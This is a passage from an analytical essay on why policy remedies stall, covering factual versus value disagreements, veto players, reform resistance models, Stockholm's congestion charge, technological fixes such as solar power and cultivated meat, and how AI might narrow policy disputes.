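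Stagnaro and colleagues did find support for one part of Kahan's case. People were more accurate overall when the right answer agreed with their politics, even after allowing for what they already believed. So people do seem to handle unwelcome evidence less well, but greater skill helps them with it rather than making the problem worse.

People can read the evidence correctly without changing their minds about a policy. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, climate sceptics read a newspaper article about either climate change or something else. The climate articles raised their belief that the problem was urgent by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), but raised an index that also counted policy support, personal actions and donations by only 0.07. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about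 Climate Change* reports an experiment in which telling people about the scientific consensus briefly changed their beliefs but had no detectable effect on their support for policy or their donations.

A small change in belief would normally produce an even smaller change in policy support, which these experiments might not have been able to detect. The difference may therefore not be due to values, though a defender of premise 3 would say it is. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Americans who believed more strongly in climate change were much more likely to support a carbon tax or a cap-and-trade scheme (a market in permits to pollute). The link held within both parties and was stronger among Republicans than among Democrats. The researchers acknowledge that opposition to the policies could instead lead people to doubt the climate science, for the reason Campbell and Kay suggest.

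### Taking apart the debate about AI

Researchers can examine the reasons people give for their views instead of trying to change their minds. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about the dangers of AI. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and compared optimists with pessimists to find where their arguments conflicted. They focused mainly on *root* disagreements, which would remain even if an optimist and a pessimist resolved all their others.

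Koçak and colleagues distinguish between claims about present facts, claims about causes, and forecasts, all of which are factual in the sense used here. Together, these made up about 85 per cent of the root disagreements over whether AI threatens human survival, while values made up 11 per cent. For disagreements over jobs, the shares were 93 and 7 per cent. Values made up about a third of the disagreements over AI companions, although that debate had too few speakers for a precise figure.

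Three pairs of guests disagree about facts, values, or both. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks catastrophic risks from AI are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about the factual question of whether the gains will be widely shared, and about the value question of whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent help for the people who lose out. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded an AI companion company, says AI companions reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he doubts that comfort from a machine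 can replace human company.

*Aligned to whom?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which campaigns against building superintelligence, argues that people with very different values could still support an international ban, since hardly anyone wants all life on Earth to end. That is plausible for people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone. LeCun shares that value with Yampolskiy but doesn't believe superintelligence would kill everyone, so the shared value isn't enough to make him support a ban.

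Counting disagreements this way has limits. Podcast guests who discuss technology for a living may argue more about mechanisms and less about morals than the public does. Speakers often leave their values unsaid, and the language models used to infer them may have missed some. The percentages also don't measure how much each disagreement matters. Altman and Dalio could settle every factual question between them and still support opposite policies, because they would still differ over whether the change is worth the harm to social stability and whether it calls for urgent action.

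Factual disagreements are not always easy to resolve either. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months. That project also found that the experts disagreed mainly about forecasts and cause and effect, but their views hardly moved closer together.

### Which disputes could information narrow?

The Dallas experiment is the best starting point for an estimate, because it measured views on actual policies and had a control group. Three days of information and discussion closed about a quarter of the gap between the parties on the proposals that divided them most. An advanced AI might close more, because it could answer people's questions for months and design trials to settle points that the experts in Dallas could only argue about. But the participants had agreed to spend a weekend listening to one another, and most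 voters never will. It seems reasonable to guess that AI could close a quarter to a half of the gap on disputed health care or economic policies among people who engage with the evidence, and much less among those who don't. The remaining gap would reflect party loyalty, self-interest and distrust of the source, as well as values.

Information should do most to narrow disputes about a policy's cost and effects, such as those over the minimum wage. The dispute over AI and jobs should also narrow as results come in, though possibly too late to inform the initial choice of policy. On climate policy, people have had decades of evidence, yet the parties in Dallas closed only 9 per cent of the gap, so a remedy that fewer people dislike may achieve more than another report on warming. Information will probably do least to narrow disputes over abortion, or disputes like the one between Kuyda and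 Huberman, who already accept the same measurements.

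## Why do remedies that already exist go unused?

What happened to remedies that experts had already worked out is a closer test of how an advanced AI's proposals would fare than opinion polls are. People may learn to live with a policy they told a pollster they opposed, or never get one they said they supported. The five cases below are well known because they stalled. Each could have stalled because of a value disagreement, a factual disagreement, a conflict of interest, a collective action problem or some mixture of these.

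### Five stalled remedies

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing harmful side effects such as pollution, and Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990. By the mid-2020s, carbon taxes and permit markets covered roughly a quarter of the world's emissions, mostly at prices well below economists' estimates of the damage those emissions cause. Australia repealed its 2012 carbon price in 2014, and Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge in 2025. In the United States, the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a national permit market by 219 votes to 212 in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

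Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon price twice, for different reasons. The 2016 proposal would have returned the money through tax cuts. Several environmental and labour groups refused to back it because they wanted the money spent on clean energy and poorer communities, and it won 41 per cent of the vote. The 2018 proposal would have spent the money that way, but oil companies paid for most of the roughly $30 million campaign against it, and it won 43 per cent. In 2021 the state legislature created a market in carbon emission permits without a public vote. Opponents forced a vote on repealing it in 2024, and 62 per cent chose to keep it.

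In *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* (2026), Samuel Dotson, an energy modeller at the American campaign group the Union of Concerned Scientists, blames slow progress on climate change mainly on fossil fuel interests and a lack of political will. The 2018 campaign fits the explanation about fossil fuel interests. "Lack of political will" is a less useful explanation because it mostly restates the fact that governments haven't acted. They haven't acted partly because of a collective action problem, since nearly all the benefit of Washington State's carbon price goes to people elsewhere.

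Delay alone can do a lot of harm here, because carbon dioxide accumulates. Dotson compares two simplified paths for American emissions that both end at zero. The one that starts later produces more than four times as much carbon dioxide along the way.

Nuclear power involves more disagreement over values. Austria finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf and then held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to switch it on. Opponents won with 50.5 per cent, and the plant has never run. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, although coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power does. Some opponents overestimate the danger of radiation. Others know the figures but think that a small chance of a ruined region is worse than a steady toll from air pollution, or that nobody should leave dangerous waste to people who can't consent to it.

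But the Austrian vote was also partly about Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. Elsewhere the obstacle has often been money. Two new reactors in the American state of Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice their original budget. Opponents of nuclear power helped create some of the rules that make reactors expensive, so cost and disagreement are hard to separate.

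Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors published their method in 2000, hoping to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which blinds hundreds of thousands of children. The first version contained too little beta-carotene. A much richer one followed in 2005, and breeders then spent years moving the trait into local varieties. An advanced AI could probably have shortened that part of the delay.

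It is less clear what an AI could have done about the rest. The Philippine government approved commercial growing of Golden Rice in July 2021, and the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the government's rice research institute. The journalist Jane Bautista reported that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects of Golden Rice and a modified eggplant. Greenpeace and Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, had led the case. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already approved the rice, according to *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* from ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the matter in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development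 in limbo* (2025).

The outcome of this seemingly factual disagreement about safety depends on how much doubt a court will tolerate, because no study can provide full certainty. Two judges who agreed that the chance of harm was one in ten thousand could still rule differently if only one of them thought it worse to permit a harm than to leave a deficiency untreated. More evidence would help only if it could meet the court's standard.

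The remedy for high housing costs in expensive cities is to let builders put up more homes, and the main obstacle is a conflict of interest. Owners near a proposed block of flats may lose a view, a parking space or some of the value of their house. Many of the people who would live in the flats can't vote in local elections because they don't live in the city yet. There is also a collective action problem, since residents of every suburb can want more homes in the region but prefer that they go up in another suburb.

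Disagreement about facts plays a larger part than one might expect. Christopher Elmendorf, Clayton Nall and Stan Oklobdzija asked Americans in cities and suburbs what would happen if their region had 10 per cent more homes. Only about 30 to 40 per cent thought prices and rents would fall, although nearly all the renters and most of the homeowners wanted them to.

California's legislature rejected bills to allow apartments near public transport in 2018 and 2020, then passed a narrower one in 2025, seven years after the first rejection. Auckland, New Zealand, moved faster, allowing denser building on about three quarters of its residential land in 2016. Permits for new homes there roughly doubled over the next few years.

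Governments spent 13 years in UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, before agreeing to start developing rules. On 21 November 2026, they agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but they didn't commit to making it binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

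The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the reluctant governments as those that have the technology. This suggests a conflict of interest, because a dispute mainly about whether it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill would not obviously divide governments by who can build the machines. A collective action problem makes agreement even harder. A government might prefer a world without autonomous weapons but refuse to give them up first, especially as inspectors would struggle to check what software a drone was running.

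Abortion is closer to a pure value disagreement than any of these cases. If people had shared the same values, Austria might have switched on its reactor, and Golden Rice might have stayed in Philippine fields. But oil companies would still have had a reason to fight a carbon price, and homeowners would still have had a reason to fight a tower next door. The five cases therefore give much better support to the conclusion that remedies can go unused for decades than to premise 3, which attributes this to values.

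### How one objector can outweigh a majority

The Geneva talks took place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified. Its decisions require consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as ABC News explains. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued more generally that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart.

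Suppose a country has a carbon tax of $20 a tonne, and three veto players must approve any change. Each has a preferred level and accepts any tax at least as close to that level as the current $20.

| Veto player | Favourite tax | Will accept |
|---|---|---|
| President | $60 | $20 to $100 |
| Lower house | $80 | $20 to $140 |
| Senate | $30 | $20 to $40 |

The tax can rise to $40 at most, even though two of the three want it much higher. Adding a fourth veto player that prefers $50 would not change this limit, because it would accept everything the senate accepts, but adding one that prefers $15 would rule out any increase. The worse everyone finds the present policy, the more it can be changed. If there were no tax yet, for example, the senate would accept anything up to $60.

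The result is the same whether the senate prefers $30 because of its values, because of coal companies in its members' states, or because it expects factories to move abroad. But the reason affects what an AI could do. If an AI convinced the senators that fewer factories would move, and their preferred tax rose to $45, they would accept a tax of up to $70. Better information could therefore raise the tax a great deal even if the three bodies still preferred different amounts.

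France shows how much the number of veto players matters. In 1974 its government launched a programme of dozens of reactors without a vote in parliament, and the country now gets around two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. The programme went ahead despite large protests because opponents had fewer ways to stop it than opponents in countries that held referendums.

Reformers can sometimes move a decision to a body with fewer vetoes, as California did when it overrode its cities on housing. Supporters of a landmine ban did the same internationally when they left consensus-based talks and signed their own treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. The countries that matter most would probably also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons made this way.

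### When a remedy threatens the people in power

Veto players can also reject a remedy because it would weaken them. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson ask why some rulers blocked technologies that would have made their countries richer. A ruler can collect more tax from a richer economy, but railways and factories also create merchants and city workers who may later remove him. If he expects to lose power this way, he may block the technology because he won't be there to collect the extra taxes.

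In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers tend to allow new technology when they face strong competition, because they would lose power if they fell behind, or when they are very secure, because they have little to fear from it. The rulers who block it are mostly those in between, who are safe enough to resist change but could lose their position if it came. Their examples are Austria-Hungary and Russia, whose rulers held back railways and industry in the early nineteenth century. Russia changed course after it lost the Crimean War in 1856, when backwardness had become a military danger.

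The theory matters most for remedies that change institutions. A ruler may welcome an AI's cancer drug and still reject its plan for independent courts. Even if the AI explained the benefits of those courts perfectly, he might refuse because he understood that they would limit his power. Foreign competition could push rulers to accept such changes, as it did in Russia, if countries that adopted an AI's proposals became much stronger than those that didn't.

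### Voting down a reform that most people would gain from

Voters can also reject a remedy when all of them are rational and a majority would gain from it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that this can happen when people know how many will gain but not who. Rodrik gives a simple example in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform* (1996).

A country has 100 voters. A reform would give 51 of them 5 zlotys each and cost the other 49 voters 1 zloty each, so the net gain is 5 × 51 − 1 × 49 = 206 zlotys. If everyone knew how they would fare, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49.

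Suppose that only 49 of the winners know who they are. The other 51 voters know that two of them will win and 49 will lose, and each has the same chance of being a winner. Each therefore expects to lose about 0.76 zlotys, since (5 × 2 − 1 × 49) ÷ 51 ≈ −0.76. All 51 vote no, and the reform fails, even though no voter is foolish or afraid of risk and all of them, while self-interested, agree on the reform's overall effects.

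Uncertainty can also help a reform to pass. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, scaled to 100 voters, 30 people would gain 3 each and 70 would lose 0.67 each. Only ten of the winners know in advance that they will gain. The other 90 voters expect an average gain of about 0.15, so they vote yes. Once the reform takes effect, 70 people discover that they have lost and can vote to repeal it. If voters reject a reform, nobody finds out whether they would have gained, so they have no reason to vote differently next time, and repeated votes therefore favour keeping things as they are.

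Fernandez and Rodrik used the model to explain a pattern in trade policy. Governments in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s opened their economies against the wishes of business. Business owners, who had not known beforehand which firms would do well, later became the strongest defenders of the new policies. These cases show that opposition can vanish after a reform, but because the governments were authoritarian, the cases don't show how a democracy could enact such a reform in the first place.

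AI could break this kind of deadlock. In Rodrik's example, it would only have to identify the two unknown winners, and the reform would then pass by 51 votes to 49. It would also help voters defeat the reform that harms 70 of them. Accurate personal forecasts would bring the result closer to what voters would choose with hindsight, which would sometimes mean fewer reforms. The voters would have to believe the forecasts, and the 49 losers would still object. Promising to compensate them may not help, because the winners could use their majority to break the promise afterwards.

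In *Rodrik and Economic Policy Reform*, a post on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Rodrik refuses to consider that voters may systematically underestimate how much reforms would benefit them. The American housing survey gives some support to Caplan's view. Both explanations treat the deadlock as a problem of information rather than values, but Rodrik's implies that voters need to know how a reform would affect them personally, while Caplan's implies that they need a better understanding of economics.

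### Waiting for a crisis

Conflicts of interest can be large even when a reform does a lot of good. Rodrik measures the conflict by dividing the money a reform moves between groups by the overall gain. He takes a 50 per cent tariff on imports that make up a fifth of consumption, and assumes a 1 per cent fall in price raises demand for them by 2 per cent. The ratio is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 × 2) = 5, so abolishing the tariff moves five pesos between groups for every peso of overall gain, and the people who lose that money have a reason to object.

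If inflation is ruining nearly everyone, a government can combine the tariff cut with measures that stop the inflation. Rodrik calculates that the ratio for such a package can fall well below one. This may be why several Latin American governments opened their economies only after a collapse.

A crisis can also drag on when everyone wants it to end. Rodrik describes a model by the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen in which two groups both suffer from inflation, but the one that gives in first pays most of the cost of stopping it. Neither knows how much the other is suffering, so each waits for the other to give in, and the remedy comes late even though neither disputes it. By Rodrik's figures, Bolivia did not act until 1985, when annual inflation had reached 23,455 per cent, whereas India acted in 1991 at 16 per cent.

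Rodrik warns that the claim that crises cause reform is almost impossible to disprove. If a country in crisis hasn't reformed, someone can always say the crisis is not yet bad enough. The wide gap between India and Bolivia also means that the theory is little help in predicting how long an AI's proposal would go unused.

### How Stockholm came to accept a charge it had opposed

For decades, transport planners had recommended charging drivers to enter crowded city centres, but few cities had dared to do it. In January 2006, Stockholm began a trial that charged drivers €1 to €2, depending on the time of day, each time they crossed into or out of the inner city on a weekday. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and queues shrank by 30 to 50 per cent.

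Stockholm had not agreed to its congestion charge in advance. Eliasson (2014) recounts in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that the Social Democratic mayor had promised before the 2002 election that there would be no tolls. But her party needed the Greens' support to govern the country, and the Greens demanded a trial of the charge. Opponents called for a referendum, expecting to win, and politicians scheduled it for after the trial. In September 2006, 53 per cent of Stockholm's voters chose to keep the charge.

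Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, brings together six surveys that asked people how they would vote. Leaving out those who didn't know, support developed like this:

| Year | Stage | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Before the trial | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Charge permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge permanent | 67% |
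| 2011 | Charge permanent | 68% |

Eliasson finds little evidence that people changed their minds because they saw the roads clear. Belief that the charge reduced congestion rose slightly in 2006 and had fallen back to about its old level by 2011. Support more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who said the charge had no effect. It also rose from 15 to 53 per cent among drivers who often paid. Fernandez and Rodrik's model doesn't explain this well either, because in their model support should rise among people who discover they have gained and fall among those who discover they have lost.

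Eliasson suggests several other causes. People tend to resist any change, so once the charge was normal, they resisted abolishing it. Many had also feared disruption that never came. And few people had a settled view of road pricing, so they based their opinion on a more familiar subject. They would dislike the charge if they thought of it as a tax, but might approve if they thought of it as an environmental measure.

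Before the trial, a standard traffic model predicted that traffic would fall by 16 per cent during charging hours, and it fell by 20 per cent. Although the forecast was roughly right, support for the charge dropped as the starting date approached. More accurate forecasts, such as an AI might give a government, would probably not have made much difference, because people had to live with the charge before they would support it.

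Most people in Stockholm opposed the congestion charge when it began and only later came to support it, which is evidence against premise 4, that adoption needs agreement. The case also weakens premise 3. Support doubled from 34 to 68 per cent in six years, and the city's values can hardly have changed enough in that time to explain the rise, so much of the opposition in 2005 must have had causes other than values.

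Trials do not always win people over. In Gothenburg, support rose after a congestion charge began in 2013, but 55 per cent voted to abolish it in a referendum the next year. According to Börjesson's *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, politicians kept the charge because they needed the revenue for a package of transport projects. Support in Stockholm reached over 70 per cent by 2013, then fell to 60 per cent in 2016, when the city raised the peak charge by 75 per cent and extended it to a bypass. Edinburgh's voters rejected a charge before it began, according to *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging* by T&E, a European campaign group for cleaner transport.

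The Swedish charges also changed before they were adopted. Stockholm's politicians left the bypass free in 2006 because they thought the public would not accept a charge without a free route. Börjesson finds that political parties came to support the charges mainly because the revenue brought national money for local projects. The largest project in Gothenburg's package, a rail tunnel, returns an estimated 45 cents in benefits for every euro spent. An AI asked only to reduce congestion would probably not recommend that tunnel, but the charges might not have survived without such projects.

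### The disputes that people forget

Stalled remedies are easy to remember because people still argue about them, so a list of famous deadlocks exaggerates the power of disagreement. Oil and chemical companies defended leaded petrol for decades, but every country has now stopped selling it for ordinary cars, and hardly anyone mentions that dispute as an example of a divided society. Dotson cites the international effort to repair the ozone layer, which also required many governments to act against the wishes of an industry.

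Surveys in Stockholm show that some people forgot they had warmed to the city's congestion charge. In 2006, 29 per cent of those surveyed were supporters who said they had become more positive about the charge that year. When people were asked about 2006 in Eliasson's 2007 survey, only 13 per cent recalled becoming more positive. The share who didn't know how they would vote rose from 8 per cent in 2006 to 19 per cent in 2007, and newspapers that had covered the charge almost daily lost interest. A list of Sweden's great controversies drawn from the news would have included the charge in 2004 but probably not in 2011.

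The list also omits remedies that nobody proposed because they were sure to fail, which makes disagreement look weaker than it is. The best way to avoid both problems is to choose the disputes before knowing how they end. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues took a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, D.C., and followed them for up to four years. Policy did not change in about 60 per cent of cases, but when it did, the change was usually large.

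This sample covers only issues that somebody was paying lobbyists to pursue, in a country with unusually many veto players, so its failure rate is probably higher than the rate for remedies in general. Four years is also a short time in which to judge failure. California's housing bill would have counted as a failure after four years, but it became law after seven.

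## Which remedies can spread without general agreement?

Stockholm's congestion charge began without majority support, but the city government and the national parliament still had to approve it. Many remedies need less approval than that, and some need more.

| Who must consent | Example | How disagreement can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer | a cancer drug, a solar panel | too many buyers refuse, or a government bans it |
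| One firm | a cleaner recipe for cement | managers refuse, or building codes rule it out |
| One government | a carbon tax, independent courts | a veto player refuses |
| Many governments | a treaty on autonomous weapons | an important country stays out |

Cement accounts for roughly 7 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. If an AI found a cleaner recipe that cost no more, a manufacturer could use it even if voters disagreed about climate change. The manufacturer might have to wait until building codes allowed the new cement, just as patients must wait for a regulator to approve a new drug. So even a remedy that a single buyer can adopt usually needs the government to allow it, but getting a government to allow something is easier than getting it to act. A deadlocked legislature will not pass a carbon tax, but a product that is already legal stays on sale because the legislature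 cannot agree to ban it either.

### Amodei's argument from individual choice

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes some comfort from this difference. He worries that some people will opt out of AI's benefits, as some already refuse vaccines. The people least able to make good decisions might reject the technologies that would help them decide better, and so fall further behind. He thinks it would be wrong to coerce them. But he observes that movements against technology have historically had "more bark than bite". Most people eventually adopt health and consumer technologies that they can choose for themselves, while the technologies that do get held back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions.

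Mobile phones fit this pattern well. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 2 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000 and more than 80 two decades later. Amodei notes that phones spread there through markets, without philanthropy. But government policy still affected how fast they spread. Kenya let private companies compete, and by 2010 it had about 60 subscriptions per 100 people. Neighbouring Ethiopia kept a state monopoly and had about 8, though Ethiopians presumably wanted phones as much as Kenyans did.

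Amodei gives examples but doesn't count cases, and societies may decide collectively about some technologies partly because people already fear them. Societies let individuals choose their phones because a phone mostly affects its owner, but they decide together about reactors because an accident could ruin a region. Letting individuals decide about reactors would not make the neighbours any less afraid. Collective decisions can also succeed, and Amodei himself cites the eradication of smallpox, which governments achieved through a top-down campaign.

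Vaccine refusal is a harder case. Where nobody is immune, one person with measles infects about 15 others. For an outbreak to die out, each case must infect fewer than one other person on average, so more than 1 − 1/15, or about 93 per cent, of people must be immune. Two doses protect about 97 per cent of those who get them, so roughly 96 per cent of people must get both doses.

In the United States, the share of children starting school with both doses of measles vaccine fell from about 95 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.5 per cent in 2024–25. The country had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in over thirty years. Amodei is right that most people adopt the vaccine, but a small minority who go without it can bring the disease back for others, including babies too young to be vaccinated. A cancer drug doesn't need such wide uptake to work, so if a tenth of patients refuse it, the other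 nine tenths still benefit.

### Weinberg's technological fix

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, looked for ways to reduce the number of decisions needed to solve social problems. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he argued that these problems are hard because solving them means persuading many people to behave differently, whereas building the atomic bomb was comparatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to do it. He therefore proposed looking for technological fixes, including ones that would only make a problem easier to resolve.

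One of his examples was the intrauterine device, a contraceptive that a woman has to accept only once, whereas she has to remember to take the pill every day. He also favoured safer cars over campaigns for careful driving, and desalinated seawater over persuading Californians to give up their green lawns. He suggested that the hydrogen bomb had done more for peace than religious leaders had, by making a large war suicidal.

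Weinberg's forecasts have a mixed record. He had little doubt that huge nuclear-powered desalination plants would appear on dry coasts within ten to twenty years. Countries did build many large desalination plants, but hardly any run on nuclear power. He also thought early experience in India showed that women could easily be persuaded to accept the intrauterine device. The number of Indian women having one fitted peaked within about a year of his article, then fell as reports of pain and bleeding spread. A remedy that requires one decision from each person is easier to spread than one that requires hundreds, but people can still refuse it.

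Weinberg conceded that technological fixes are often incomplete, replace one social problem with another, and require social action to implement. But he thought they would give reformers more options and more time.

In 2008, science policy researchers Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for telling when a technological fix will work, summarised in ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. First, the technology itself must contain most of what links the problem to its solution. A vaccine does, so it works even in a badly run health system. Second, people must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Third, research should improve an existing standard technical core, as two centuries of work have improved vaccines. The teaching of reading has no such core, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that it had become more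 effective over a century.

An AI could change which problems meet these rules. An AI tutor used by millions of children might provide the core that the teaching of reading lacks, since its developers could compare results and improve every copy at once. The second rule is harder for new technology to satisfy, because it requires some agreement about what counts as success. People who disagree about almost everything else can agree that fewer children should die of malaria, but they are less likely to agree on what a better history curriculum would achieve. Technological fixes can therefore avoid disagreement about methods and behaviour much more easily than disagreement about goals.

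### How solar power got cheaper than the argument

Solar power is perhaps the best example of a technology that reduced the need for agreement. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new large solar farms cost about 42 US cents per kilowatt-hour on average in 2010 and about 4 cents in 2024, adjusted for inflation. Solar's share of the world's electricity rose from less than 1 per cent in 2014 to about 7 per cent in 2024.

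*The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, explains why cheaper clean technology could matter so much to climate diplomacy. Negotiators normally argue over who should bear the burden of cutting emissions. If clean technology costs less than fossil fuel, every country will want it and there will be no burden to share. Amodei similarly expects AI to lower the cost of climate action, making many objections to it moot.

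The growth of solar power in Pakistan and Texas supports this reasoning. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, equal to more than a third of the capacity of its existing power stations, largely because households and factories wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid electricity. Texas, whose leaders oppose most climate regulation, has more large-scale solar capacity than California.

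Solar panels became cheap because some governments subsidized them when they were expensive. From 2000, Germany guaranteed producers of solar power a high price for twenty years and charged electricity customers for the difference. China later supported the factories that mass-produced panels. The price of panels has fallen by about a fifth each time the world's installed capacity has doubled, so each early buyer made the technology cheaper for later ones. Agreement in a few countries let the rest adopt solar power without settling their disputes about the climate.

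Cheap solar panels have spread widely, but they have not ended those disputes and have only partly solved the problem of emissions. A 2021 Ohio law lets counties ban large solar and wind farms, and more than twenty have done so in at least part of their territory. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were at a record high in 2025, partly because demand for energy was also growing.

### When the fix becomes the dispute

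Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells, looks like an ideal technological fix because people could keep eating chicken without slaughtering chickens. Amodei lists it among the technologies that could reduce reliance on factory farming. In 2023 the US government allowed two Californian companies to sell it.

Florida banned the sale of lab-grown meat in May 2024, and Alabama soon did the same. By March 2026, Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas had passed bans too, according to DTN's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026). South Dakota became the eighth state that month. A little over a fifth of Americans live in these states. Yet the meat had appeared only at expensive restaurants and private tastings, according to Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy*. Quartz also cites a 2024 Purdue University survey in which about 60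 per cent of people were willing to try it.

The bans on lab-grown meat have several causes. Judge Brasher (2026), in *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, notes that Florida's policymakers called the product experimental and cited the threat to the state's farms. The first is at least partly a factual concern about safety, and the second is a conflict of interest. But a trade association of cattle producers said it wasn't worried about the competition, and Scott-Reid (2025), in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading*, reports that some ranchers oppose the bans. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said he was protecting people from "the global elite's plan" to make the world eat such meat, or insects. Opponents seem to dislike both the product and the people they associate with it. Campbell and Kay's idea of solution aversion would predict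 something similar, although their experiments were small.

A person's own values can conflict over a ban on cell-cultured meat. South Dakota's governor, Larry Rhoden, vetoed a permanent ban in February 2026, writing that he wouldn't eat the products himself but that banning a lawful food went against the state's values, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Food and Beverage Litigation and Regulatory Update*. The next month he signed a ban lasting from July 2026 to June 2031. Indiana and Texas have two-year bans. CSG Midwest's *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest* (2026) describes other responses, ranging from labelling rules to an Illinois task force on how to support the industry.

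Upside Foods, one of the Californian companies, argued that federal approval should override Florida's ban. In March 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend the ban, because federal law governs the company's ingredients and facilities but does not require states to allow sales. A separate claim about interstate trade was still before a lower court.

The bans may do less harm than their number suggests. Production is expensive, and industry experts cited by Quartz think it could take 10 to 15 years for cultivated meat to become common in shops. A five-year ban might expire before many people could have bought any. Companies can meanwhile develop their products elsewhere, perhaps including Britain, where sales could begin in 2027, according to Species Unite's *Another US state bans cultivated meat*. But the bans do qualify Amodei's distinction, because a remedy that people could choose individually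 becomes a collective decision if enough legislators want it to.

Self-driving cars are more of a collective matter, because a passenger who chooses one also exposes pedestrians to it. They take Weinberg's preference for safer cars over better drivers to its limit by replacing the driver. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, compared its cars' record over 56.7 million miles with that of human drivers in the same cities. It found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, but such crashes are rare, so the true reduction could be much larger or smaller.

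Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, cite resistance to self-driving cars as a case where defending existing arrangements hinders progress. Some of the resistance comes from conflicting interests, since taxi and lorry drivers could lose their jobs. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a plan to allow limited robotaxi services outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. Other opponents object to companies testing machines on streets without other road users' agreement, and they could hold that view even if they accepted all of Waymo's figures.

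California got around some of this opposition by giving the decision to the state. In August 2023 its regulators let Waymo and a rival, Cruise, run paid services around the clock in San Francisco, although city officials objected. Two months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, abandoned the robotaxi business in late 2024. Waymo continued, and by the end of 2025 it was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities. Disagreement has delayed self-driving cars in New York but has not stopped them from spreading elsewhere.

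### Remedies that one party can start alone

A government that cannot persuade the others may act alone. The most discussed example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Aircraft could do this by spraying sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere. Dozens of governments could afford such a programme. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that one that started small and grew would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years.

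Suppose five countries could cool the world by putting sulphur into the stratosphere, and they want 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 degree of cooling. If they need a unanimous treaty, there will be no cooling, because one country wants none. If they decide by majority vote, they will settle on the median, 0.3 degrees. But if each can act alone, the country that wants a full degree can provide it, and the others have no easy way to take the sulphur back out. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the *free driver* problem. More generally, the party that wants the least change sets the limit when every party has a veto, but the party that wants the most sets it when anyone can act alone.

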